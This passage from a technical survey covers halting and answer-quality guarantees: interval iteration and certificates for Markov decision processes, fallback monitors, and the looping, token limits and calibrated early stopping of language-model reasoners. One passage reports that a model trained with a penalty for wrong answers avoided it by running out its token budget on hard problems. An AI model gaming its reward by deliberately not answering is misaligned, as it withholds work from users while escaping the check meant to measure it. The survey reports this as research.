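The program can stop when the limits are less than 0.0001 apart, after about 460,000 passes. On Quatmann and Katoen's example, PRISM and Storm each needed roughly 300,000 passes to reach a correct answer this way.

Interval iteration is an anytime algorithm, because a user who interrupts the program early still gets two valid limits. It can also satisfice, as value iteration does in the token games. If the standard is a success probability of at least 0.3, the lower limit reaches 0.3 after about 46,000 passes, a tenth of the work. If the standard were exactly 0.5, the program would never stop.

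A fixed tolerance is of little use for rare events. Knowing that the probability of a crash is within 0.0001 of zero doesn't help someone who can accept only one crash in a million runs. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) therefore describes a version that stops when the relative difference between the limits is small, typically one in a thousand or one in a million.

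The upper limit can also get stuck. Suppose a robot can either wait or try a door that opens half the time and otherwise jams for good. Its best chance of getting through is 0.5. The upper limit starts at 1, and on each pass the robot appears to keep that value by waiting, so the limit never falls. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that this can happen wherever the agent can cycle through a group of states forever, and that the upper limit is then often 1, which is useless. Merging each such group into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out of it fixes this. For the robot, the merge removes waiting, and the upper limit drops to 0.5 on the first pass.

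### Fewer passes

Quatmann and Katoen found a way to avoid most of the waiting in processes like the slow one. For a process without choices, let *a* be the probability of success within *k* steps from some undecided state, and *b* the probability of still being undecided after *k* steps. Let *p* be the highest probability of eventual success from any undecided state. For the state that has this probability,

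*p* ≤ *a* + *b* · *p*, and therefore *p* ≤ *a*/(1 − *b*).

That state is unknown, so the program takes the highest value of *a*/(1 − *b*) over all undecided states as an upper limit on *p* and the lowest as a lower limit. The slow process has only one undecided state. After one pass, *a* is 0.00001 and *b* is 0.99998, so both limits equal 0.00001/0.00002 = 0.5, the exact answer. Larger models need more passes. Quatmann and Katoen extended the method to processes with choices and measured an average speed-up of about 20% on their benchmarks.

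Linear programming needs no stopping rule because it finds the exact probabilities in polynomial time. Value iteration can need exponentially many passes, but according to *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026), it often runs faster than general-purpose linear-programming solvers on common benchmarks. A designer with a hard deadline may therefore have to choose between linear programming, which has the better worst case, and value iteration, which is often faster.

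### Verified solvers and rounding

A correct algorithm can still have a faulty description or implementation. The published pseudocode for Quatmann and Katoen's method had a small omission that affected one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set. The model checker mcsta included a version of interval iteration for expected rewards that never converged on some inputs. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, report both errors as reasons to verify the program itself.

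Arithmetic is the main obstacle. Computers normally use floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 significant digits and round the rest, and a proof about exact numbers does not cover a program that rounds. In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023) verified programs for discounted problems in Isabelle/HOL, using exact fractions to avoid rounding. But the fractions get longer with every pass. With four hours for each of 47 planning problems, exact value iteration solved 24, while the same program with floating-point numbers solved 41 without the guarantee.

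Kohlen and colleagues kept the fast arithmetic but controlled the direction of rounding. Their program rounds down in every calculation for the lower limit and rounds up in every calculation for the upper limit. If a computer kept only three digits, it would store one-third as 0.333 when calculating the lower limit and 0.334 when calculating the upper limit. Rounding this way can widen the gap between the limits, but the true value stays between them.

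They proved this in Isabelle/HOL for the whole path from the mathematics of decision processes to LLVM code, a low-level form that a compiler turns into machine instructions. The program also caps the number of passes, which guarantees that it halts. Stopping at the cap is safe because the limits are valid after any number of passes.

The proof for the floating-point program doesn't guarantee that the limits end up close together. For exact arithmetic, Kohlen and colleagues did prove this, with a formula for the number of passes. If η is the smallest transition probability in the model and every state can reach an end state within *I* steps whatever the agent does, the limits are within ε of each other after about

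*I* · ln(1/ε)/η*ᴵ*

passes, when η*ᴵ* is small. For the slow process, with η = 0.00001, *I* = 1 and ε = 0.0001, this gives about 920,000, twice the number it needs. With η = 0.1 and *I* = 10, the formula gives almost a trillion. With floating-point numbers, rounding may stop the limits from meeting at all, so a user has to look at the gap after the run. If it is too wide, the program has halted on time without an acceptable answer.

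Kohlen and colleagues ran the program on 49 benchmark problems of one million to a hundred million states, with a tolerance of one in a million and a cap of ten million passes. The gap closed before the cap on every problem, and the program was about as fast as two unverified versions. The guarantee still depends on unverified parts of mcsta, which read the model, merge the groups of states where an agent could circulate, and convert the probabilities to floating-point numbers. An error in any of these parts could make the verified program solve the wrong problem.

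### Checking the answer instead of the solver

Under the stopping rule for discounted problems, if one exact pass changes the values by less than the threshold, the resulting policy is within ε of the best, even if a faulty program or a lucky guess produced the values. To combine speed with this guarantee, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz had a fast unverified solver do nearly all the computation in floating-point numbers, then had the verified program run one last exact pass from the solver's values. With the better of two verified methods for that pass, the combination solved 40 of the 47 problems. PRISM, which gives no such guarantee, solved 35 with value iteration.

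The solver's values here serve as a certificate, extra output that lets a simple checker confirm an answer. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) develops certificates for undiscounted problems and lists four ways an unverified tool can go wrong: bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors, and faults in third-party software. A checker protects against all of these because it checks only the result.

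To certify an upper limit on a probability, the solver supplies a number for every state, and the checker runs a single pass. If no number rises, all of them are valid upper limits. For the slow process, suppose the solver claims at most 0.6. The pass gives

0.99998 × 0.6 + 0.00001 = 0.599998,

which is no higher than 0.6, so the checker accepts. A claim of at most 0.4 would give 0.400002, and the checker would reject it. The test works because value iteration from zero starts below the claimed numbers. If a pass can't raise those numbers, it can't lift anything below them above them, so the true probability stays below them too. The solver may have run 460,000 passes to find its answer, but the checker needs only one to confirm the limit.

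Lower limits need more evidence. For the robot at the door, a pass does not rule out the claim that it gets through with probability at least 1, because waiting keeps the value at 1. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore also require a ranking function. Every state with a claimed probability above zero must have a path of known length to the goal, using only actions that maintain the claimed value. Waiting maintains the value 1 but never reaches the goal, and trying the door lowers the value to 0.5, so the checker rejects the claim. If the claim is 0.5, trying the door maintains that value and can reach the goal in one step, so the checker accepts the claim.

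Kohlen and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that the certificate checker accepts only valid limits. They also extended Storm to produce certificates and used them to confirm reference results for the standard benchmark set. With certificates, developers can keep improving the solver without redoing any proof. However, they point out that the checker has to read the whole model, which may limit its speed on large models.

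### A certificate for one knapsack

An approximation ratio gives a guarantee for the worst input, while a certificate can show that the answer to a particular input is much better than that guarantee. For the four-item knapsack of capacity 10, allowing fractions of items gave an upper limit of 49.2 on the total value. A solver can prove this limit to a checker by showing that each item's value is at most 4.8 times its weight, plus an extra 1.2 for item A, so the total value is at most 10 × 4.8 + 1.2 = 49.2.

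| Item | Value | Weight × 4.8 | Fee | Total charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 28.8 | 1.2 | 30 |
| B | 24 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| C | 23 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| D | 2 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |

No item is worth more than its total charge. A packing that fits weighs at most 10, so its charges total at most 10 × 4.8 + 1.2 = 49.2, and its value cannot exceed that. The checker only has to confirm four inequalities and one sum. It can then certify the earlier figure of 65% for A and D, and also that B and C, worth 47, achieve at least 95% of the best value. If a faulty solver left out the fee, which would make its answer look better, A's value would exceed its charge and the checker would reject the certificate.

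The charges are a solution to the dual of a linear program. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2024), in *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration*, used the same idea for decision processes too large to list state by state. Their verified program passes linear programs to an unverified solver, SoPlex, and a verified checker uses the dual solution to confirm that each answer is optimal. In their example, an administrator restarts computers in a ring, where a broken machine can affect its neighbour. With 19 computers the process has 524,288 states, and the program took 92 seconds. For larger rings, SoPlex failed to find an exact solution for the checker to confirm.

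That program approximates the values with a few simple functions, so it can't choose its error in advance and instead calculates an error limit afterwards. If the approximation has settled and one pass would change the values by at most *e*, they are within 2γ*e*/(1 − γ) of the best achievable. With γ = 0.9 and *e* = 0.1, the limit is 1.8. The user learns only at the end whether that is good enough.

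A checker can also reject an excellent answer because the certificate is too weak. Suppose a knapsack of capacity 10 has two items, each with weight 6 and value 6. Only one fits, so the best packing is worth 6, but if items could be cut, the best value would be 10. A certificate that uses 10 as its upper bound proves only that the packing achieves at least 60% of the best possible value, so a checker that requires 80% would reject the optimal packing. Better certificates exist for many such cases, but probably not short ones for every knapsack. If every optimal packing had a short proof that nothing beats it, every "no" answer to a problem in NP would also have a short proof, which most computer scientists believe is false.

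### Solver, checker, timer and fallback

A checker prevents the system from returning a bad answer, and a timer prevents it from running late, but guaranteeing a good answer on time also requires a fallback answer for runs in which the solver fails. With a 100-millisecond deadline, for example, the system prepares the fallback first, runs the solver until the 80-millisecond mark, and uses the remaining time to check the solver's answer.

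| Part | What the designer has to prove |
|---|---|
| Solver | Nothing |
| Timer | It can interrupt the solver at any point |
| Checker | It accepts only acceptable answers and finishes within 15 milliseconds |
| Fallback answer | It is acceptable and ready before the solver starts |

The checker's time bound requires a limit on certificate length, since a faulty solver could send a billion lines. With these proofs in place, the solver can be any program, including a neural network whose workings nobody understands. Melo and colleagues' output filter has a similar design, but it waits for the model to halt.

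Suppose a good-enough knapsack answer is one worth at least half the best possible value. The repaired shortcut, which also considers the single most valuable item, quickly finds such an answer on every input. For the four items, it picks A and D, which become the fallback. If the solver returns B and C in time, the checker confirms that they fit and are worth more than A and D, and the system returns them. If the solver crashes, runs out of time or proposes A, B and C, which are too heavy at 16, the system returns A and D.

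The solver improves the typical result, but only the fallback's quality is guaranteed. If the standard rises to 90% of the best value, A and D no longer meet it. The designer could instead prepare the fallback using the rounding scheme with a 10% error, but for a hundred items this takes about ten million updates, which must fit into the time available.

Engineers apply the same idea to machines that act continuously. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine, with a simple, verified controller as backup. A monitor switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which the backup could no longer keep it safe. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) gives the Boeing 777 as an example, with a sophisticated flight controller backed by a simpler one based on the older 747.

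For example, a robot might be driving towards a wall at 2 metres per second, with a fallback that brakes at 1 metre per second squared and a monitor that checks every half second. Between checks, the complex controller could accelerate the robot to at most 2.5 metres per second and move it 1.125 metres. Braking from that speed takes another 3.125 metres, so the monitor can leave the complex controller in charge only if the wall is at least 4.25 metres away. The monitor repeats this calculation at every check with the current speed and distance. If the robot can stop safely at one check, it can still do so at the next, so by induction it never hits the wall, whatever the complex controller does.

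### When no fallback is safe

The induction has to start from a safe state. A robot moving at 2 metres per second towards a wall 1.5 metres away needs 2 metres to stop, so no monitor can prevent the collision. The designer has to prove that the robot starts in a state from which it can recover, and that the monitor keeps it within the set of such states.

Doing nothing is often a poor fallback. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a doctor who postpones treatment may harm the patient. Airlines plan for this by carrying enough fuel to reach another airport, so a fallback exists throughout the flight. A designer can likewise have a reasoner decline a task at the start, while declining is still harmless. The reasoner can also pass the decision to a person, but this guarantees an answer in bounded time only if someone is sure to respond before the deadline.

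For some tasks, such as the four-item knapsack with a standard of 40, finding an acceptable fallback requires solving the problem itself. The designer must then lower the standard, allow more time, or accept "no answer" as an outcome and find out how often it will occur.

Even a safe fallback can cause trouble if the system uses it often, and the proof that each fallback answer meets the stated standard doesn't limit how often that happens. A car that brakes hard whenever its planner is late may never hit anything in front of it, but it may be hit from behind. Someone who knows which inputs slow the solver down can also trigger the fallback on purpose.

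### When the model is wrong

All these proofs and certificates apply only to the model that the designer supplies. If the machine that earns 1 at every step actually has a 1% chance of breaking down for good after each step, its true value with γ = 0.9 is 9.17, while the model gives 10. With γ = 0.99, the true value is about 50, while the model gives 100. In both cases, value iteration with ε = 0.1 would still satisfy its stopping rule, and a checker would accept the result.

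Undiscounted problems can be even more sensitive. In the slow process, if the probability of failure at each step is 0.00002 instead of 0.00001, the probability of eventual success falls from one-half to one-third. An engineer would have to watch the process for millions of steps to tell these two failure probabilities apart. Running 460,000 passes to compute the answer to within 0.0001 makes little sense if nobody knows the inputs that precisely.

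One remedy is to give the program a range for each probability and have it compute the worst case. Haddad and Monmege extended interval iteration to models with such ranges. If success and failure each have a probability between 0.000005 and 0.00002 per step, the chance of eventual success can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. That answer is much less precise than 0.5, but it holds for every process within the ranges.

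The fallback also relies on a model, though usually a simpler one. The proof for the robot assumes only a top acceleration, a braking rate, and correct readings of speed and distance. On a wet floor the robot might brake at only half the assumed rate, and stopping from 2.5 metres per second would take 6.25 metres instead of 3.125. A robot that switched to the fallback 4.25 metres from the wall could hit it, even if the monitor and controller were both verified. If the designer uses the wet-floor rate in the proof, the monitor has to take over at about 7.4 metres, and on a dry floor the robot will often brake unnecessarily.

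## Language-model reasoners: step limits and statistical guarantees

The proofs for decision processes start from a written model of the task. Nobody has a comparable model of how a language model will answer questions in ordinary language. A designer can still prove that a language model stops on time, but has to test how good its answers are. With enough test problems, the results can support a guarantee about the average quality of the answers.

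### How text generation can run forever

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The network has a fixed number of layers, so one pass always halts. But to write an answer, a program repeatedly runs the network, picks a token and adds it to the text, stopping only when it picks the end marker. Nothing forces that marker to become more likely as the text grows, so this loop has no ranking function.

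Picking tokens at random doesn't give a time bound either. If the end marker always had a probability of at least one in 1,000, the program would halt with probability one, after at most 1,000 tokens on average. But about one run in 22,000 could still last more than 10,000 tokens. Many real systems don't guarantee even this minimum, because they discard unlikely tokens before picking one, and the end marker may be among them.

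A token limit restores the guarantee that the model halts. If each token takes at most 20 milliseconds to generate, even when the text is at its longest, a limit of 4,000 tokens ends the run within 80 seconds. Reasoning models write out a chain of steps before they answer, and the limit usually covers both the steps and the answer. A run can therefore halt on time with no answer, which *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) calls overflow.

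An agent program calls the model again after each action, so that loop needs a step limit too. Melo and colleagues proposed one, and the main agent frameworks provide it. According to *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), the limit must cover the whole path by which results return to the model. Suppose two agents may each take 50 steps on a task and can hand it to each other. If the count restarts at every handover, they can pass the task back and forth forever.

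A shared spending limit prevents this, with the remaining budget as the ranking function. If every model call costs at least one cent and the program blocks any call that would exceed the budget, $5 allows at most 500 calls across all agents.

### How often models fail to finish

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens (words or word pieces) appeared at least 20 times. With little or no randomness in the choice of tokens, a version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses and one with 32 billion in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30%, although QwQ-32B, whose answers it was trained on, looped in only 4%.

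They explain this gap by what a small model fails to learn. In one experiment, the training examples take the correct next step 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. A model that can't tell which of five possible steps is correct spreads the 70% evenly, giving each step 14%. Going back to the start, at 30%, is then the most likely choice, so a program that always takes the most likely choice goes back every time.

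More randomness removed most of these loops, but the small models still wrote longer responses than their teacher. Randomness is also less effective against loops that repeat an idea in different words. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed AIME answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In 83% of the failed answers generated without randomness and 48% of those generated with it, the model returned to a line of reasoning it had already rejected.

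A designer also cannot rely on a larger model to avoid loops, since *Circular Reasoning* (2026) found no significant link between size and looping in the models it tested. The type of output also matters. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B, under default settings, looped in 0% of responses when asked for prose but 21% when asked for structured output, such as data files.

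Large commercial models also run out of tokens. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports that GPT-5, reasoning at medium effort, hit the token limit on 3% to 25% of binary additions, depending on how the researchers wrote the numbers. A generous limit doesn't remove the problem entirely, since some runs in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) had not produced an answer of their own after 32,000 tokens.

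### Answers from unfinished reasoning

A program can instead insert the marker that ends the reasoning while some tokens remain, so that the model has to answer from its reasoning so far. Chen and Li (2026) tried this in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, using Qwen3-8B on 500 mathematics problems with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. Correct answers rose from 7.6% to 28.6% of the problems, but wrong answers also rose, from 0.4% to 10.6%.

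Answers are much less reliable when the reasoning is cut off before it finishes. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, *The Coupling Tax* (2026) used a limit of 512 tokens and found 99.0% accuracy when the reasoning finished and 31.8% when the limit cut it off. Part of this gap exists because harder problems need longer reasoning, so the limit cuts off more of them. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) avoids that effect by cutting the reasoning on every problem by the same proportion. Removing the last quarter of the reasoning barely reduced accuracy, and nearly half of the correct answers stayed correct when the last three-quarters was removed.

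Partial reasoning can be worse than none. In *Broken Chains* (2026), a Gemini model solved 67% of AIME problems without reasoning and 17% with truncated reasoning. A designer who sees this pattern could ask the model for a quick answer first and keep it as the fallback.

Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) made a model continue after it would have stopped. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) places the turning point at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones.

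When models stop by themselves, much of the apparent decline in accuracy over longer runs is a selection effect. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) points out that runs which finish early are disproportionately correct, so the runs still going are less accurate as a group, even if no answer has got worse. On 262 hard mathematics problems, only nine runs (3.4%) went from a correct early answer to a wrong final one.

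### Teaching a model when to stop

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to decide when a doctor has asked a patient enough questions. They found points in simulated conversations where one question and its answer raised a separate diagnostic model's success rate by at least 50%. They then copied each conversation and replaced that exchange with one that left the success rate below 30%. The model learned to write down its reasons, then stop after the original and continue after the copy. Because both versions have the same number of questions, it couldn't learn to stop merely because a conversation was long, as a model trained on ordinary examples had.

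CaRT led to more correct diagnoses than always stopping after a fixed number of questions equal to CaRT's average. It kept this advantage on skin conditions, which were not part of its training, while the untrained model and the one trained on ordinary examples both did worse than stopping after a fixed number. A version for mathematics solved more AIME 2025 problems with fewer tokens.

The decisions were often wrong. When Liu and colleagues tested the models on pairs of nearly identical conversations, CaRT chose correctly between stopping and continuing 66% of the time, compared with 57% for the untrained model. A version that didn't write down its reasons was right 85% of the time. None of these figures is a guarantee, so a program that uses CaRT still needs a limit in case the model never stops.

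Rewards can also teach a model not to finish. Chen and Li trained one version of Qwen3-8B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and another with the same rewards except −1 for a wrong answer. All the results below use the limit of about 4,000 tokens.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model run to the limit | 7.6% | 0.4% | 92.0% |
| End the reasoning early and ask for an answer | 28.6% | 10.6% | 60.8% |
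| The same, after training with rewards for correct answers | 41.4% | 18.9% | 39.7% |
| The same, after training that also penalized wrong answers | 29.4% | 10.2% | 60.4% |

With the penalty, an attempt is worth making only if it is more than 50% likely to be correct. On harder problems, the model could avoid the penalty by using up its tokens, and the share of runs that hit the limit rose from 36% to 58%.

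*Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) proposes that agents that edit software estimate the size of a task before starting. The paper's method, E3, assigns each task to one of three levels: an edit in a single place, edits across several files, or a change that requires tracing how files depend on each other. The agent tries the smallest plan for that level, runs a check, and moves up a level only if the check fails. This loop halts after at most three attempts if each attempt and each check halts.

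On 121 simulated edits, E3 succeeded every time and reduced resource use (a weighted sum of time, tokens, tool calls and files read) by 85% compared with an agent that reads everything first. It used 16% less than a stronger rival that adapts its reading to what it finds, though the rival used less on the hardest tasks. E3's estimates don't have to be accurate. When Yin and Feng reworded the instructions, the share of correct estimates fell from 85% to 67%, but E3 still completed every task, with 9% more resource use. Without the step that moves up a level, E3 completed only 85% of the original tasks. Its perfect score is partly due to the simulator, in which any agent that has read the right files can make the edit, and to a reliable check at the end.

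### A threshold chosen from 499 problems

Some programs ask the model for a provisional answer at intervals and stop once its confidence reaches a threshold. A reported confidence of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of such answers are correct, so the designer has to choose the threshold from data. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) gives a rule for this. The designer runs the program on a calibration set of problems with known answers and counts the errors at each threshold. With 499 problems and an error limit of 5%, a threshold is allowed if it causes at most 24 errors. The program uses the lowest allowed threshold so that it stops as early as possible.

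For *n* problems and an error limit α, the permitted number of errors is α(*n* + 1) − 1, rounded down. Here that is 0.05 × 500 − 1 = 24. The formula adds one problem and subtracts one error to allow for the next problem, which the program hasn't seen.

1. Suppose that raising the threshold never turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Each problem then has a critical level. The program gets it wrong if the threshold is below that level and right otherwise. (If even full reasoning fails, the critical level is above every threshold.)
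2. At most 24 of the 499 critical levels are above the lowest allowed threshold, so this threshold is at least as high as the 25th-highest critical level.
3. The program gets a new problem wrong only if its critical level is above the threshold. In that case, it is among the 25 highest of all 500.
4. If the new problem comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be in any position among the 500. The probability of an error is therefore at most 25/500, or 5%.

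With fewer than 19 problems, the formula gives a negative number, so no threshold is allowed. No threshold is allowed either if full reasoning gets 25 or more of the 499 problems wrong. The program then has to decline to answer, or the designer has to accept a higher error limit.

Chen and Li use the rule to decide which finished answers to release. They score each answer by the improbability of its least likely tenth of tokens under the model, and withhold answers that score too high. A looser threshold releases every answer that a stricter one would, so loosening it can never reduce the number of wrong answers released. The assumption in step 1 therefore holds automatically, with the direction reversed.

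With an error limit of 6.5%, the trained version of Qwen3-8B answered 33.9% of the 500 test problems correctly and 7.1% incorrectly. The 7.1% is slightly above the limit because the guarantee applies to the average over possible calibration sets and test problems. Over 2,000 random divisions of the data, the share of wrong answers averaged 6.41%.

The guarantee fails if new problems differ from the calibration set. When Chen and Li applied thresholds from their main problem set to Omni-MATH, a harder set, a smaller Qwen model answered 9.8% of problems incorrectly under the shorter token limit and 12.8% under the longer one. New thresholds based on 300 Omni-MATH problems brought both figures below 6.5%.

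### When longer reasoning changes a correct answer

Step 1 of the proof fails if a model finds the correct answer and later abandons it. The model's answer might be correct at a threshold of 0.7, wrong at 0.8 and correct again at 0.9, so the problem has no single critical level. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* found such reversals in only 3.4% of runs on hard problems, but the proof requires that they never occur.

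*Conformal Risk Control* proves that without this assumption the true error rate can come arbitrarily close to 100%, whatever the limit. In a milder example, there are 19 calibration problems and the limit is 5%, so the rule approves a threshold only if it causes no errors on those problems. Suppose there are 300 thresholds, and each causes an error on 20% of problems, independently of the others. Any one threshold has a 1.4% chance of causing no errors on the 19 problems, so there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 300 causes none. The rule would approve that threshold, and the program would get 20% of new problems wrong. The danger is smaller in practice, because neighbouring thresholds usually give similar answers.

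One repair is to count an error at a threshold if the program makes one there or at any higher threshold. This restores the proof but permits less early stopping. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead requires that adding one problem to the calibration set has little effect on the method's result. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) limits how far the error rate can exceed its target.

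In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) keep a version of the assumption and name it as their main limitation. This version applies to the average error rate, so individual answers may change back and forth. Their program also has a second threshold, which ends a run if the model's confidence isn't rising fast enough. This saves tokens on problems the model can't solve and would otherwise work on until it hit the limit. With 50 calibration problems from past AIME contests, error rates on new problems stayed below their targets. Thresholds chosen without a correction for the small sample often led to error rates above the targets.

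### Learn-then-Test

Learn-then-Test doesn't require the error rate to only rise or only fall across the candidate rules, because it tests each rule separately. For a limit of 5%, it calculates the probability of seeing so few errors if the candidate's true error rate were 5%. On 499 problems, that probability is about 4% for 16 or fewer errors and about 6% for 17 or fewer. A designer who wants 95% confidence can therefore approve a candidate with at most 16 errors, compared with 24 under conformal risk control.

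Testing more candidates makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, as in the example with 300 thresholds. The designer therefore fixes an order beforehand, usually from the most cautious candidate to the least, and tests the candidates in that order until one fails. A candidate with a true error rate above 5% can be approved only if the first such candidate in the order passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time. If error rates rise and fall along the order, the procedure may stop too soon and save fewer tokens, but the guarantee still holds. With 19 problems it would approve nothing, since even a candidate that makes no errors needs at least 59 problems to pass.

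*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) applies this method to four reasoning models and five sets of problems. It counts a problem as lost if full reasoning answers it correctly but early stopping doesn't. Full reasoning loses nothing by this definition, so it is always available as a fallback when no candidate passes.

In one of their examples, Qwen3-32B had to work out Allen's age in ten years, given that his and Darrell's ages are in the ratio 11 to 7 and add up to 162. Asked for its current answer at intervals as it reasoned, it gave 99, 99, 112, 119 and then 109, which is correct. It reached 109 by 512 tokens but kept reasoning until 1,060. A 512-token limit would have saved about half the tokens, but a 256-token limit would have produced a wrong answer.

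Dong and colleagues compared a fixed token limit for every problem with a learned rule that uses the model's confidence and whether its answers have settled. Both had to keep lost problems to at most 5%, with 95% confidence. The table shows the tokens each saved with Qwen3-32B and on average across all 15 combinations of model and problem set.

| Problems | Fixed limit | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
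| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| Average of all 15 combinations | 20.5% | 22.7% |

The learned rule is barely better on average, so a designer gains most by testing both rules on the problems the system will face. When rules approved on one set of problems were used on another, they lost more than 5% in 18 of 44 cases. Recalibrating on the second set corrected all 18.

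The limit covers only lost problems, not those the model gets wrong even with full reasoning. Qwen3-32B answers 63% of the graduate-level questions in GPQA-Diamond correctly with full reasoning, so under a rule that loses at most 5% of problems, it may still get 42% wrong.

### Averages and checked answers

An error limit of 5% applies to the average over problems, so it guarantees nothing about a particular answer. If one problem in 20 is about geometry, the program can get every geometry problem wrong and still meet the limit, even though a user who asks only about geometry would never get a correct answer.

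The error limit applies to the share of all problems answered wrongly, so the error rate among the answers a user sees can be higher. On Omni-MATH, with an error limit of 6.5% and a limit of about 4,000 tokens, Chen and Li's system answered 16.7% of problems correctly and 5.8% wrongly, and withheld the rest, so about one in four released answers was wrong. Chen and Li also used Learn-then-Test to try to certify an error rate among released answers. On Omni-MATH they succeeded in only 3 of 72 cases, each time for a limit of 30%.

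A proof assistant or another exact checker gives a much stronger guarantee where one exists. If a language model writes a proof in Lean and Lean accepts it, the theorem follows from the stated assumptions, however unusual the problem or poor the model. As with certificates, the checker may still be faulty, or the formal statement may not express what the user meant. An exact checker also makes repeated attempts useful. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of producing a valid proof, ten attempts produce at least one 97% of the time, and the checker identifies it. Medical diagnosis has no exact checker that could pick out a correct answer from ten attempts.

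Researchers can check responses on many mathematics benchmarks, such as AIME, only because someone has already written down the answers. A user with a new problem has no answer to compare against, so the system needs a formal proof or a statistical guarantee.

The two kinds of guarantee can also be combined. Once a checker has accepted a proof, the program can keep it, so a longer time limit never turns a success into a failure. Conformal risk control can then set the time limit. If at most 24 of 499 calibration problems end without an accepted proof within that limit, a similar new problem has at most a 5% chance of doing so, on average. Any proof the program returns is valid.

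### What proofs about agent workflows cover

Recent proofs that agents halt are mostly about the program around the model. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) describes a loop that rewrites a draft and is meant to stop when the meaning no longer changes much. It proves that the loop ends within a maximum number of rounds, whatever the drafts contain. The proof is short because a counter goes up by one each round and the program always stops the loop when the counter reaches the maximum. The paper only conjectures, with support from experiments, that successive drafts become more alike on average.

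The proof shows only that the loop ends if every round ends. A timer outside the loop has to interrupt any call to the model or to an outside tool that takes too long, so that every round ends.

*$\lambda_A$* (2026) defines a small formal language for combining agents, in which a loop with a limit of *n* ends by step *n*. It distinguishes a loop that reaches a proper stopping condition from one that the limit cuts off, which may have no finished result. The paper also examined 663 agent configurations from GitHub and found six other ways of stopping. 86 configurations used a cap on the number of iterations, while some relied on the model to write an agreed closing phrase. A cap always stops the loop if the program enforces it, but a model may never write the phrase.

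Another approach is to prove halting from the structure of the workflow. *Bounded Loops* (2026) discusses an earlier theorem about workflows drawn as graphs without cycles. In these workflows, each step runs only after the steps it depends on and never runs again once finished, so a ten-step workflow ends after at most ten runs. The theorem doesn't cover the common case where a failed test sends the work back to an earlier step. A designer can allow this by limiting how many times each step can repeat. If each step can repeat at most three times, a ten-step workflow ends after at most 40 runs.

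*Lean4Agent* (2026) describes workflows in Lean and checks, among other things, that connections are valid and steps are reachable. These checks find design errors regardless of how the model behaves, but they don't establish halting, because a workflow with a path to its final step can still get stuck in a cycle.

*The 4/δ Bound* (2025) assumes that a language model writing code has a fixed probability δ of passing each of four stages, with a verifier checking the code. If the program repeats each stage until it succeeds, a stage takes 1/δ attempts on average and the whole process takes 4/δ, which is eight attempts for δ = 0.5. The assumption fails if the model keeps making the same mistake, because its chance of passing is then close to zero after the first failure. When the assumption holds, the process ends with probability one, but no number of attempts is certain to be enough. The designer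 still has to add a cap and a fallback answer to guarantee a deadline.
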